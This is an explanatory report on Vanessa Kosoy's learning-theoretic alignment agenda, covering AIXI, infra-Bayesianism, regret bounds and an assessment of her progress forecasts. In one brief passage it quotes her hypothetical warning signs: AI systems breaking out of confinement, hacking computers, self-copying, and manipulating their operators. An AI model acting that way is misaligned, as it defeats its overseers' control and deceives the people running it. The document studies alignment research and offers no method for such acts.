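# Progress estimates in the learning-theoretic alignment agenda, and how they compare with the results

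## What the agenda is trying to prove

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. It aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let someone write down an AI design and prove, under explicit assumptions, that the design is aligned. Vanessa Kosoy set out the programme in 2018 and restated it in a long overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

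The overview lists five key problems. Kosoy called herself "fairly optimistic" about the programme, but gave no probability or date for solving any of the five. Judging progress therefore requires knowing what would count as a solution to each problem.

### Why a theory, and why a theory of agents

In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy defined an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. She meant the definition to cover humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. She concentrates on agents because the catastrophes she fears would come from systems that plan, and the remedy she has in mind, an AI capable enough to defend people against dangerous AIs, would also be such a system. In the same interview, she doubted that systems that imitate human text could go far enough beyond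 their training data to provide this defense and still stay aligned.

She argues for proof by comparison with cryptography. A security proof confines all the doubt to a list of assumptions, which people can check one at a time. The system can still be unsafe, for example if a user chooses a birthday as a password. A chain of plausible steps is worse than a proof because any step may hide an assumption that nobody wrote down. Experiments alone don't satisfy her either, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result will carry over to a larger system or a new kind of algorithm. She also expects the theory to help people who never calculate anything with it, just as the concepts of heat and entropy help engine designers think.

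The 2023 overview also gives a broader argument for why Kosoy works on questions that look remote from safety. She argues that if nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it without anyone knowing why or how is probably unaligned. The second claim depends on her stated premise that alignment is a small target, which designers will miss if they leave out anything significant. A reader who thinks ordinary training lands close enough to the target has no reason to accept the second claim.

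### AIXI

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's simplified model of an ideal agent, and asks what is missing. AIXI combines older ideas. An agent that begins in ignorance has to revise its beliefs as observations arrive, and Bayesian probability theory supplies the rule for doing so. The agent also needs beliefs to start from, and AIXI takes them from the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Each hypothesis about the environment is a computer program, and a program of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of about 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit of description halves the weight. Finally, the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. In symbols, AIXI follows the policy π (a rule that fixes an action for every possible history) that maximizes

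Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · V(π, q),

where the sum runs over all programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(π, q) is the expected utility of following π if q is the true environment.

Kosoy considers the common criticisms of expected utility a "nonproblem". Critics often object that the axioms behind it are questionable and that people don't behave as if they had a utility function. She treats the theorems that derive expected utility from a few axioms as evidence for the concept, and gives more weight to the body of theory that grew out of it, including game theory and control theory. People who learn that they have been acting irrationally tend to change what they do, which suggests to her that their irrationality reflects limited computing power or noise more than what they want. She would reconsider if someone produced a demonstrably better alternative, or a concrete problem that expected utility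 cannot handle.

### Computation

No computer can run AIXI. Researchers have tried limiting the programs in the prior, as Jürgen Schmidhuber did with his speed prior, but the resulting agent is typically still far too slow to use. At the other extreme, some priors cover small Markov decision processes, which are environments with a fixed list of states where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. With these priors, an agent can get close to optimal behaviour in a reasonable time.

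The real world has too many states to list. A hundred objects with two possible conditions each have 2^100 joint configurations, more than 10^30. The workable priors also usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and they assume that the agent can undo every mistake. Without that assumption, approximating the best policy is NP-hard even for a handful of deterministic hypotheses, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Kosoy instead wants what she calls a frugal universal prior, which favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and still permits efficient planning and learning.

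### Guarantees for one particular world

AIXI is optimal on average over all the environments in its prior. But an agent acts in only one of them, and it may do badly there despite a good average. Kosoy therefore asks for what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, a proof that the agent approaches optimal behaviour in whichever environment of a given class is the real one. If an AI has to learn human values, such a guarantee would show whether it has enough data and how long the learning takes. She takes human history as a hint that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions, and their descendants design rockets.

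The usual measure is regret. Over T steps,

regret(T) = (expected reward of the best policy for the true environment) − (expected reward of the learner).

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this loss that holds for every environment in the class. Learning succeeds when regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. For example, if regret grows as the square root of T, a learner might lose 1,000 units of reward in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million. Its average loss per step would fall from 0.001 units to 0.0001.

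AIXI has no such regret bound, and the plainest reason is traps, which are irreversible transitions after which the agent cannot repair a mistake. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever and action B leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, while in another environment the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin loses an average of half a unit of reward per step in both environments, and any other way of choosing does worse in one of them. Whatever the agent does, its regret in at least one of them grows in proportion to the number of steps T, because its first action fixes all later rewards before it can learn which environment it is in.

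Assuming that there are no traps is not enough to secure the guarantee, as Kosoy shows with a password-guessing game. A terminal accepts a secret string of n bits, which the agent types one bit at a time. The right string takes the agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, and a wrong string sends it back to the empty prompt. Nothing in the game is irreversible. One would hope for a regret bound that grows modestly with two quantities, K and D. K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, and D, the diameter, is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. After all, K measures how much there is to learn, and Russo and Van Roy had proved for a simpler setting that regret scales with the square root of a similar quantity. In the password game, both K and D are roughly proportional to n.

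With n = 20, the password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the environment, and an agent that knew the password would start collecting reward after 20 keystrokes. An agent that doesn't know it faces 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates, and each failed attempt eliminates only one. It may need about a million attempts, and on average it needs half that, or about ten million keystrokes. If, for illustration, the hoped-for bound were the square root of K × D × T, with K and D both 20, the bound on loss over ten million steps would be about 63,000. The expected loss is about 7.6 million. Multiplying the bound by a constant could close this gap for n = 20, but no constant works for every n. If T is always the time needed to try half the passwords, the agent's expected loss is about three quarters of T for any n, while the bound becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of T as n grows.

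Kosoy blames the definition of the guarantee, since no agent could have done better. The password is random and can only be found by brute force, so she proposes treating it as noise in the environment rather than knowledge the agent should have acquired.

Nonrealizability, which may be a defect of the agent itself, occurs when the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider. This is normal for a realistic agent, because it can only work with hypotheses it can feasibly compute, and the world contains the agent, other agents and much else that it can't. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, has no hypothesis for a world with another AIXI in it. Statisticians have a rich theory of nonrealizable learning for tasks such as classification. But Kosoy told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that virtually all the theory of reinforcement learning,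 where an agent acts and receives rewards, assumed that the true environment was among the agent's hypotheses. Her overview two years later cites a few exceptions.

The difficulty is greatest when agents must model each other. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this with "reflective oracles", devices that answer questions about agents that consult those same devices. But many reflective oracles are possible, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Kosoy objects that this amounts to having a central authority design the agents to be compatible.

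### Values, viewpoint and the recognition of agents

AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, but people care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. In the 2023 overview, Kosoy objects to the obvious fix of replacing the unobserved quantity with its expected value given the observations, which would make the agent's utility depend on its best estimate of the malaria count. The objection is that an expected value averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about the estimate may not be a guarantee about the world the agent is in. Two agents with different sensors also have no common scale for comparing their estimates, and one is needed to define what it means for an AI's preferences to match a person's. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology, where an ontology is the list of things a utility function can refer to.

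A related defect, which she calls Cartesian privilege, is that an agent built like AIXI in effect assigns itself a special place in the universe. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how briefly a program can describe the agent's own inputs and outputs. Physicists instead call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple, even though the same physics would be very complicated as a set of equations for the colours that fall on one person's retina. Two agents like AIXI in the same room can come to believe quite different things, because each gives weight to the possibility that someone is simulating its own experiences in particular.

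AIXI specifies what an ideal agent would do once someone has fixed its goals. In the last of the five problems, Kosoy also wants to start from an existing system and determine whether it is an agent and, if so, what its goals are. An AI that is to learn values from people needs this, and so does anyone who worries that training might produce an agent by accident. Shane Legg and Hutter took a step towards it by scoring any policy with the sum that AIXI maximizes. But the score depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length, and on a reward that someone must choose beforehand.

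An older objection to inferring a system's goal from its behaviour is that, whatever the system does, some utility function rewards exactly that. By this standard, every system is perfectly rational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from this kind of reasoning that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees because she expects a penalty on complicated explanations to exclude the contrived ones, though she concedes that nobody should expect a meaningful answer for a rock.

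### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the agenda, though people often take it for the whole. It is aimed chiefly at nonrealizability, and Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel (who writes online as Diffractor). In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution. In infra-Bayesianism, at its simplest, a hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Brittany Gelb's introductory *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses the standard term "credal set". For a single event, the set is an interval of probabilities, and Kosoy's example to Filan was 0.3 to 0.45. The idea is more useful in richer worlds, such as an endless string of bits. The hypothesis that every second bit is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions that agree on this, whatever they imply about the remaining bits, which may follow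 a pattern that no computer could reproduce. A Bayesian agent also has to commit to some computable guess about those remaining bits, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can leave them open. It can spread its prior over many such partial descriptions and exploit one that turns out to hold.

A set of distributions does not yield a single expected utility, so the agent picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), call the imaginary opponent who selects the worst case Murphy. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, the agent would pay at most 0.3 for a ticket that returns 1 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for no less than 0.45. The rule gives the agent a minimum expected utility, and an agent that faces no real opponent will usually do better. Kosoy and Appel also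 apply the framework to environments that predict the agent's choices, which are nonrealizable too because an agent cannot contain a complete model of something that is modelling it.

### The people and the documents

Kosoy is the source of most of the agenda's ideas and of most of the public statements about its progress. Appel worked out much of the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism: by the account in the 2020 introduction, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the posts and completed the proofs. Gergely Szűcs has applied infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agenda's response to the problem of the privileged viewpoint, to the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and has studied rewards that an agent cannot observe. Since the people who stated the expectations also wrote most of the reports of results, the published papers and proofs are a firmer check than their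 summaries. The main documents are these:

- 2018: Kosoy's first post on the agenda. In 2023 she still mostly stood by its philosophy.
- August 2020: the infra-Bayesianism sequence. Appel and Kosoy promised further posts, without dates, on game theory and on nonrealizable bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.
- 2021: Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism.
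- April 2023: the overview, with its five problems and 18 numbered research directions. Many of the directions bear on more than one problem.
- 2024: Kosoy's thesis on linear infra-Bayesian bandits and an article by Hanna Gabor on "infra-Bayesian haggling", an approach to interactions among several agents, both in May; recorded lectures in October.
- After October 2024: Kosoy's comment on her own overview, for the LessWrong forum's review of posts from 2023. She lists in it what she and others had achieved since the overview, and mentions a draft that she hoped her students would finish during 2025.
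- 2025 onward: *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, which they announced in April 2025. Kosoy's Alignment Forum page also carries the abstract of her work on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once. Her review comment had announced that paper as forthcoming.

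## What Kosoy said about the chance and date of success

Kosoy does not appear to have given a probability that the agenda as a whole would succeed, or a year by which she expected to complete it. She thought it more likely than not that a good theory of deep learning would exist within a decade. She was fairly optimistic that her own agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come soon enough. She ended the 2023 overview by mentioning the year 2028. Comparing these statements with later events first requires deciding which are precise enough to turn out wrong.

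### What it takes to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast takes an event that observers can recognise, a date and a probability. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens by the date and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

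Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance that someone will prove a certain theorem by the end of 2030. If the proof appears in time, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for someone who knows nothing about the questions.

Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A researcher who believes 60% and states 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the same researcher claimed 90%, the expected score would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though, because even when the probabilities are exactly right, four in ten 60% forecasts will fail.

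Statements about research rarely include everything the formula needs. They come in roughly four kinds:

- A probability with a date, like the 60% forecast above, yields a score once the date arrives.
- A date without a probability, such as "we will have the proof by 2030", can turn out true or false. But nobody can tell whether the speaker was nearly certain or barely leaning that way.
- Confidence without a probability or a date, such as optimism that a proof exists, has no day on which it fails, although a counterexample could still refute it.
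- A plan whose steps have no dates lets observers check how far the work has got. It doesn't let them say that the work is behind schedule.

### A theory of deep learning within a decade

Kosoy came closest to giving a probability with a date when she wrote about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI. She expected "pretty good theory in a decade, more likely than not", because theorists had already made considerable progress and the problem, though far from solved, didn't seem intractable. She wrote this in or before April 2022, when a commenter on LessWrong quoted it.

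The commenter also quoted Kosoy's comparison of herself with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In her reading, Yudkowsky thought a good theory of rational agents was still a long way off, whereas she had "a model of how this theory will look like" and a concrete pathway to constructing it. She was expressing confidence in her own agenda, but she gave no probability or date. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview published in the same month, gives an idea of what such a pathway might involve. Kosoy explained there that infra-Bayesianism can supply a counterpart first of classical probability theory, and then of reinforcement learning and its regret bounds. The commenter quoted her to ask one of the field's founders for an opinion, because very few people seemed able to evaluate her claims directly.

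Kosoy didn't define "pretty good theory", but she told Petillo in December 2023 what was still missing. Engineers had found, mostly by trial and error, the details that make neural networks work, and nobody could explain well why those details mattered. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce its errors. Mathematicians understand why this reaches the best solution when the error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl. The plot for a neural network doesn't have that shape, but gradient descent tends to succeed anyway.

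Some theorems make deep learning's success more puzzling. They show that in some cases neither gradient descent nor any other feasible algorithm will find the right weights, even if the network could represent the data perfectly. Real data must therefore have some property that makes learning possible. Kosoy expected this property to have a simple mathematical description, because deep learning works on material as different as text, sound and images. She guessed that it has to do with compositionality, the fact that the world is largely made of parts that can be described separately. At the time, theorists had results for networks of two or three layers and other simplified cases, and she said they were "not close yet" to the full answer.

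That gives a reasonable test for the forecast. A mathematical description of the property, with a proof that networks of realistic depth can learn data that have it, would surely count as pretty good theory. Fair-minded judges could disagree about whether a partial account would count.

The probability is vague too. "More likely than not" covers everything above 50%, so it can't be given a single Brier score. If Kosoy meant 55%, her score would be about 0.20 if the theory arrives and 0.30 if it doesn't. If she meant 95%, the scores would be about 0.003 and 0.90. With any probability above 50%, she would do better than someone who guessed 50% if the theory arrives, and worse if it doesn't.

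The forecast can't have failed yet either, because a decade from April 2022 ends in April 2032, or somewhat sooner if she wrote the remark well before the commenter quoted it. Until then it can only come true, which makes early tallies of such forecasts misleading. If someone made ten of them in 2022 and three had come true by 2026, counting only the settled ones would make the record look perfect, and counting the other seven as failures would make it look poor.

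Kosoy told Petillo only that she hoped people would "eventually" explain how deep learning works. The wording is weaker than "more likely than not", but she wasn't discussing the earlier forecast, and the two statements are compatible.

Others have been much gloomier. *Quick Paper Review* reports pessimism about deep learning theory among people who build AI systems and among academics, including some who used to work on such theory. It says that independent safety researchers, apart from perhaps three or four groups, had long since given up on it. The reviewer considered the paper under review, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* by Simon and colleagues, more a manifesto for one research programme than a neutral assessment. The reviewer later became slightly more positive, at least about mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks through the statistics of their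 neurons. This is weak evidence against Kosoy's forecast, since it is one person's impression of other people's attitudes. The future tense of the paper's title does suggest that even the optimists thought the theory had yet to arrive.

Kosoy's agenda could succeed even if the forecast is wrong. She told Petillo that a theory of agents might make AI safer in three ways. Researchers could combine it with a theory of deep learning, or with strong conjectures about deep learning, to reason about the systems companies build. They could use it to design new algorithms whose behaviour they understand from the start. Or they could prove that simplified algorithms are aligned and argue that practical ones resemble them closely enough. As a precedent for the third approach, she cited deep Q-learning, a neural-network method modelled on a simpler one that has a mathematical theory. Only the first approach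 requires progress on deep learning theory.

Conversely, other researchers could produce the theory without advancing Kosoy's agenda, so the forecast would be a poor measure of her programme even if it included a number. The theory and her agenda do overlap. In an undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she wrote that her work on compositional learning "may explain" how deep learning generalises from its training data, or might instead lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

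### Optimism about the agenda itself

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, from April 2023, contains the clearest statement about the whole programme. Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda leads to a solution to alignment, but thought it "much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time", meaning before dangerous AI does. She gave no probability that the agenda would succeed, and "fairly optimistic" should not be converted into one, because readers would pick different figures. She also declined to forecast whether a solution would arrive in time.

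She said she was optimistic because progress had been "pretty good" relative to the hours people had put in, and because the work had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the entire endeavour. She also wrote that, in absolute terms, most of the work still lay ahead.

These judgements are consistent with each other, but they don't imply a date, which also depends on how much work remains and how many people will do it. For example, if 100 person-years of work remained and could be divided perfectly, five researchers would need 20 years and 20 would need five years. Kosoy estimated neither the remaining work nor the number of researchers, though she planned to recruit more and hoped this would speed up progress considerably.

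The absence of a fatal obstacle is encouraging but limited evidence, because most of the project is still to be done and most of its possible obstacles are in the part that nobody has tried. Kosoy also meant obstacles to the whole endeavour, so a component could still have a serious problem. In her later review comment, she called the monotonicity problem by far the biggest issue with infra-Bayesian physicalism, and hence with the alignment protocol that depends on it. She had already discussed that problem in the overview and evidently remained confident in the programme.

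It would also be hard to say exactly when her optimism had proved justified. Kosoy would accept rigorous conjectures with strong support, like those cryptographers rely on, in place of a proof. The finished AI could range from one that runs an algorithm with formal guarantees, in formally verified code, to one that only loosely follows the mathematical model, with a convincing argument that the differences don't matter. In the latter case, whether she had succeeded would depend largely on who had to be convinced.

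The theory could also succeed more modestly. Kosoy told Petillo she hoped it would either provide stronger arguments that AI is dangerous or show that everyone can relax. Either result would be a major achievement, but a proof that AI is dangerous would not by itself solve alignment.

Kosoy was optimistic about the agenda, but she called the particular protocol she proposed "still fairly speculative". Her plan for turning it into a working AI lists steps but no dates. The plan mentions 100 years only in a hypothetical where all research on AI capabilities has stopped and the builders have that long to get the system running.

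### The year 2028

Kosoy closed the overview with "See you all in 2028!" and the footnote "I hope..." Just before this, she wrote that there was "a lot of work and perhaps not that much time" and that she hoped the article would bring in more researchers.

She didn't explain the date. She probably expected to write another status report. Her first two accounts are from 2018 and 2023, and the second has "Status 2023" in its title, so a third would be due in 2028 if she kept to the five-year gap. The footnote may express doubt about whether she would write it, or it may be a darker joke about whether anyone would be around to read it. On either reading, she didn't promise to solve alignment by 2028.

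The remark therefore gives a date without a probability, and even the event is a guess. A new overview in 2028 would show that the programme was still running, but not that its mathematics works. If none appeared, Kosoy might have chosen another way to report her results.

### How long "in time" might be

Whether a solution arrives in time depends on how fast the theory progresses and on when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. In December 2023, Petillo asked Kosoy when the problem needed to be solved by. She replied that a solution in five years would be better than one in ten, and one in ten better than one in 20. She gave these figures to say that sooner is better, not as forecasts.

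She then gave her actual view, that AI posing a risk to humanity's survival was still "multiple decades" away. Expecting artificial general intelligence within ten years seemed to her "a little extreme". She called the estimate her personal opinion and gave no probability. It contrasts with the April remark that there was "perhaps not that much time", but both can be true, because several decades may be too short for a project with most of its work ahead of it.

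Kosoy told Petillo that having more time was the only thing that made her less pessimistic than other people at MIRI, who had turned towards influencing policy because they thought there was too little time to develop the theory. By her account, then, news that dangerous AI was close would remove that reason for hope, but it wouldn't show that the agenda leads in the wrong direction. A reader could still believe that the mathematics would eventually work, but too late.

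Kosoy thought it "very plausible" that developers would build highly capable agents by trial and error long before anyone understood enough to align them. Regulation might delay this, and she thought the extra time should be spent on theory. She called the theory the key "in practically any world". That claim is about the work's importance, and she could have held it while giving the work a low chance of success.

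In the same interview she said that obvious evidence of danger would be AI systems going completely out of control, breaking out of confinement, hacking computers, copying themselves to other machines or openly manipulating the people operating them. She expected to see such things only "very, very, very close" to the point when it was already too late. She did not say how much time would remain or how serious a case must be to count, so a deadline cannot be calculated from her forecast.

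### Statements after 2023

Kosoy must have written her review comment on the overview between late October 2024 and early April 2025, because she mentioned the recorded lectures from October and described a paper she announced on 10 April as forthcoming. She wrote that the overview was still the best account of the agenda, but she neither repeated nor withdrew her "fairly optimistic" assessment, and the only target year she gave was for her students' draft. Good news about a component, such as a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, removes one reason for doubt but is not a new estimate for the whole agenda.

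Kosoy used bolder wording in the undated funding proposal, where she wrote that the theory "will be ultimately applicable" to analyzing threats from unaligned agents and proving that alignment protocols work. She didn't hedge this claim, but "ultimately" leaves the date open. Applicants for funding have a reason to sound confident, so the sentence is weak evidence that her opinion had changed.

Kosoy answered a question about how the project might fail. She said the group might not find a suitable researcher, might hire one who turned out not to be skilled enough, or might choose a research direction that proved largely unsuccessful. She gave no probability for any of these risks, which concerned adding one person to a small team for about a year rather than the agenda as a whole.

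Kosoy's latest known judgement of the agenda's chances is from April 2023. In May 2026, the newest item on her list of posts was the June 2025 announcement of her paper on ambiguous online learning, and the list had no overview more recent than the one from 2023. She may have revised her overall confidence in a comment or a talk, but no such revision is known.

### Labels for the outcomes

Since the Brier score can't be applied to phrases, a verbal label has to record how each expectation turned out:

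- Met: the expected result appeared, and did so by the stated date if there was one.
- Partly met: a recognisable part of the result appeared, or the whole of it under stronger assumptions.
- Late: the result appeared after the stated date.
- Replaced: the researchers dropped the original aim in favour of a different approach.
- Refuted: a proof or counterexample showed that the expected result was false.
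- Still open: the stated date lies ahead, or the question has no date and remains unsettled.
- No report found: neither a result nor news of the work's fate has come to light. The work may have failed, stalled or succeeded without anyone publishing it.

The label for every expectation in the following table is "still open", but they differ in what could prove them wrong.

| Expectation | Date of statement | Kind | What could prove it wrong |
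|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty good theory of deep learning in a decade, "more likely than not" | April 2022 or earlier | Closest to a probability with a date, but without a number | No such theory by April 2032 at the latest |
| A concrete pathway to a theory of rational agents | April 2022 or earlier | Confidence without a probability or a date | A demonstration that the pathway is blocked |
| The agenda leads to a solution to alignment, "fairly optimistic" | April 2023 | Confidence without a probability or a date | A demonstration that the approach cannot work |
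| "See you all in 2028" | April 2023 | Date without a probability | No new overview by the end of 2028, if that is what she meant |
| A working AI based on the proposed protocol | April 2023 | Plan whose steps have no dates | A demonstration that a necessary step is impossible |
| "Multiple decades" until AI poses an existential risk | December 2023 | Rough date without a probability | The arrival of such AI much sooner |

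## Learning guarantees under infra-Bayesianism

Progress on regret bounds is easier to check than progress on the agenda as a whole, because a theorem is either proved or not. Kosoy and Appel had hoped since 2020 for a learning theory based on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy published its first substantial regret bound in 2024, and she and Appel published a much more general theory in 2025. Neither work offers an algorithm efficient enough for large problems.

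### The expectations

The earliest expectations date from 2020, when Appel and Kosoy promised a post on nonrealizable bandit problems, and 2022, when Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism could supply a counterpart to reinforcement learning theory. No probability or deadline is known for either.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* was more specific in April 2023. Under Direction 3, infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, Kosoy reported a consistent rule for updating beliefs. She also had one analysis of regret, for a type of bandit problem, and announced it as an upcoming paper called "Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits". She then listed four extensions:

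- Direction 3.1 was to extend the bandit results to "full-fledged" infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, where actions can change the state of the world. Kosoy thought it might be interesting to find a result that included a theorem by Tian and colleagues as a special case.
- Direction 3.2 was to find an infra-Bayesian analogue of Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension, which measures, roughly, how long a learner can keep meeting actions whose results its earlier trials don't settle.
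- Direction 3.3 was to analyze how much computation learning requires in the bandit setting.
- Direction 3.4 was to study the same setting with beliefs more general than convex sets of probability distributions.

Direction 11 concerned ordinary reinforcement learning. Kosoy wanted a "canonical" dimension, a quantity that determines how hard a class of environments is to learn. She suggested that this direction might have lower priority because academic researchers were already working on it.

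Kosoy was proposing research topics rather than forecasting results, so a topic that nobody took up isn't a failed prediction. An outcome label can still record whether anyone did the work.

### Regret against the worst case

Ordinary regret compares a learner with the best policy for the true environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows many environments, so it needs a different benchmark. In a bandit problem, each option is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. Let m(x) be the lowest expected reward per round that a hypothesis H allows for arm x. Over N rounds,

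regret(N) = N × (the highest m(x) of any arm) − (the lowest expected total reward of the learner that H allows).

The last term covers every way the environment can behave without violating H. Payoffs may drift from round to round or depend on the learner's earlier actions.

Suppose H allows arm A to yield between 0.4 and 0.8 units per round on average, and arm B between 0.5 and 0.6. Arm B has the better worst case, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. A learner that isn't given H has to experiment. If it pulls A 300 times and B 700 times, its worst-case reward is 300 × 0.4 + 700 × 0.5 = 470, and its regret is 30.

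If A in fact pays 0.8 every time, a learner that always pulls B has zero regret under H, even though it earns at most 600 and could have earned 800. But *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that a regret bound holds for every true hypothesis in the class, and several can be true at once. The guarantee is therefore as good as the most favourable true hypothesis in the class. For example, if the class also contains the hypothesis that A pays at least 0.7, the benchmark for that hypothesis is 700, and a learner with low regret must come close to it.

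A stricter standard would compare the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, as researchers usually do when an adversary controls the rewards. Appel and Kosoy reject this standard for reinforcement learning because an earlier impossibility result shows that, in some environments of the kind they study, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with episode length.

With only two arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits can meet the stricter standard. They do nearly as well as the best fixed arm, and always pulling B earns at least 500 on average. But their regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so they are useless with infinitely many arms unless the reward depends on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy's paper addresses problems that lack this regularity.

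### Linear bandits

The announced paper, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), appeared in May 2024 as Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and each route crosses another road at a set of lights. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and a slight change in timing might send many drivers to the other destination.

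No fixed probability distribution describes this behaviour, so the standard theory of stochastic bandits does not apply. Methods for adversarial bandits fail too, because there are infinitely many possible timings and the reward can jump from one to the next. A learner can still estimate the total number of trips and look for timings that keep waiting times low however the drivers divide.

Kosoy's theorem rests on four assumptions:

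- A hypothesis constrains only the average outcome.
- The constraints are equations, such as a fixed average for beach and cinema trips combined, and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- The hypotheses lie in a space with finitely many dimensions, and the constraints depend on them linearly.

Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest worst-case reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it discard a substantial part of the set. It is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what will happen under that hypothesis. The learner earns well unless this optimism is wrong in a way that costs reward, in which case the outcomes reveal the error and the set shrinks. This can happen only a limited number of times.

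Without logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N, the bound is proportional to

(R / S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N.

Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent constraints that each hypothesis imposes. S is the sine of an angle, which is small when the constraints barely touch the edge of the range of possible outcomes. R acts like a condition number, which is large when small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate. If a gap, as Kosoy defines it, separates the best arm from the other arms, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

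She also proved lower bounds showing that D_Z, R and S matter. In one family of problems where R grows as N^(3/2), every algorithm has regret proportional to N, so its average regret per round never shrinks to zero. She left open whether a bound must depend on D_W. Her upper bound was loose for ordinary linear bandits, a special case of her setting, because it grows with the square of the dimension while the best earlier bound grows linearly.

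Excluding inequalities is a more serious limit. It rules out even the example with arms A and B, because when the learner observes only the reward, a hypothesis must either fix an arm's average reward exactly or leave it completely open. Kosoy excluded inequalities to make the upper bound much easier to prove, but she also showed that they can make learning very slow. In one family of problems with a D-dimensional space of arms, the constraints approach inequalities, and regret in the limit grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). Again leaving out constants, this lower bound for a million rounds is 1,000 when D = 5 (the square root of N) and about 250,000 when D = 21 (N^0.9).

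The upper bound applies to expected regret, not to the probability of an unusually bad run, and the user must choose the number of rounds in advance. Kosoy's list of future work includes both limits, along with reinforcement learning, a dimension that doesn't rely on linearity, and computational complexity. Directions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 were therefore still open in May 2024.

### Decision-estimation coefficients

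By then, other researchers had made progress on Direction 11. In classification, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension largely determines how many examples a learner needs, and other kinds of prediction have similar measures. Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that reinforcement learning had nothing as good. Researchers had proved upper bounds using relatives of the eluder dimension, but without matching lower bounds they couldn't tell whether a better measure would replace all of these measures.

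Kosoy later added a note that "Foster et al achieved significant progress on this", which she hadn't known when she wrote the overview. Dylan Foster and his collaborators had introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021. Foster, Golowich and Han's *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* gave stronger bounds in January 2023, three months before the overview. Kosoy had warned in a footnote that her section on classical regret bounds carried "an especially high risk of missing some pertinent known results".

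The coefficient measures whether a learner can always find actions that either earn well or teach it something. Suppose the learner has an estimate of what each action leads to, and chooses a probability for each action. Some models of the environment will be hard to tell apart from the estimate with these actions. The coefficient is the largest expected loss of reward in any such model, when the learner has chosen its probabilities to make that loss as small as possible:

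dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of [best expected reward in M − expected reward of p in M].

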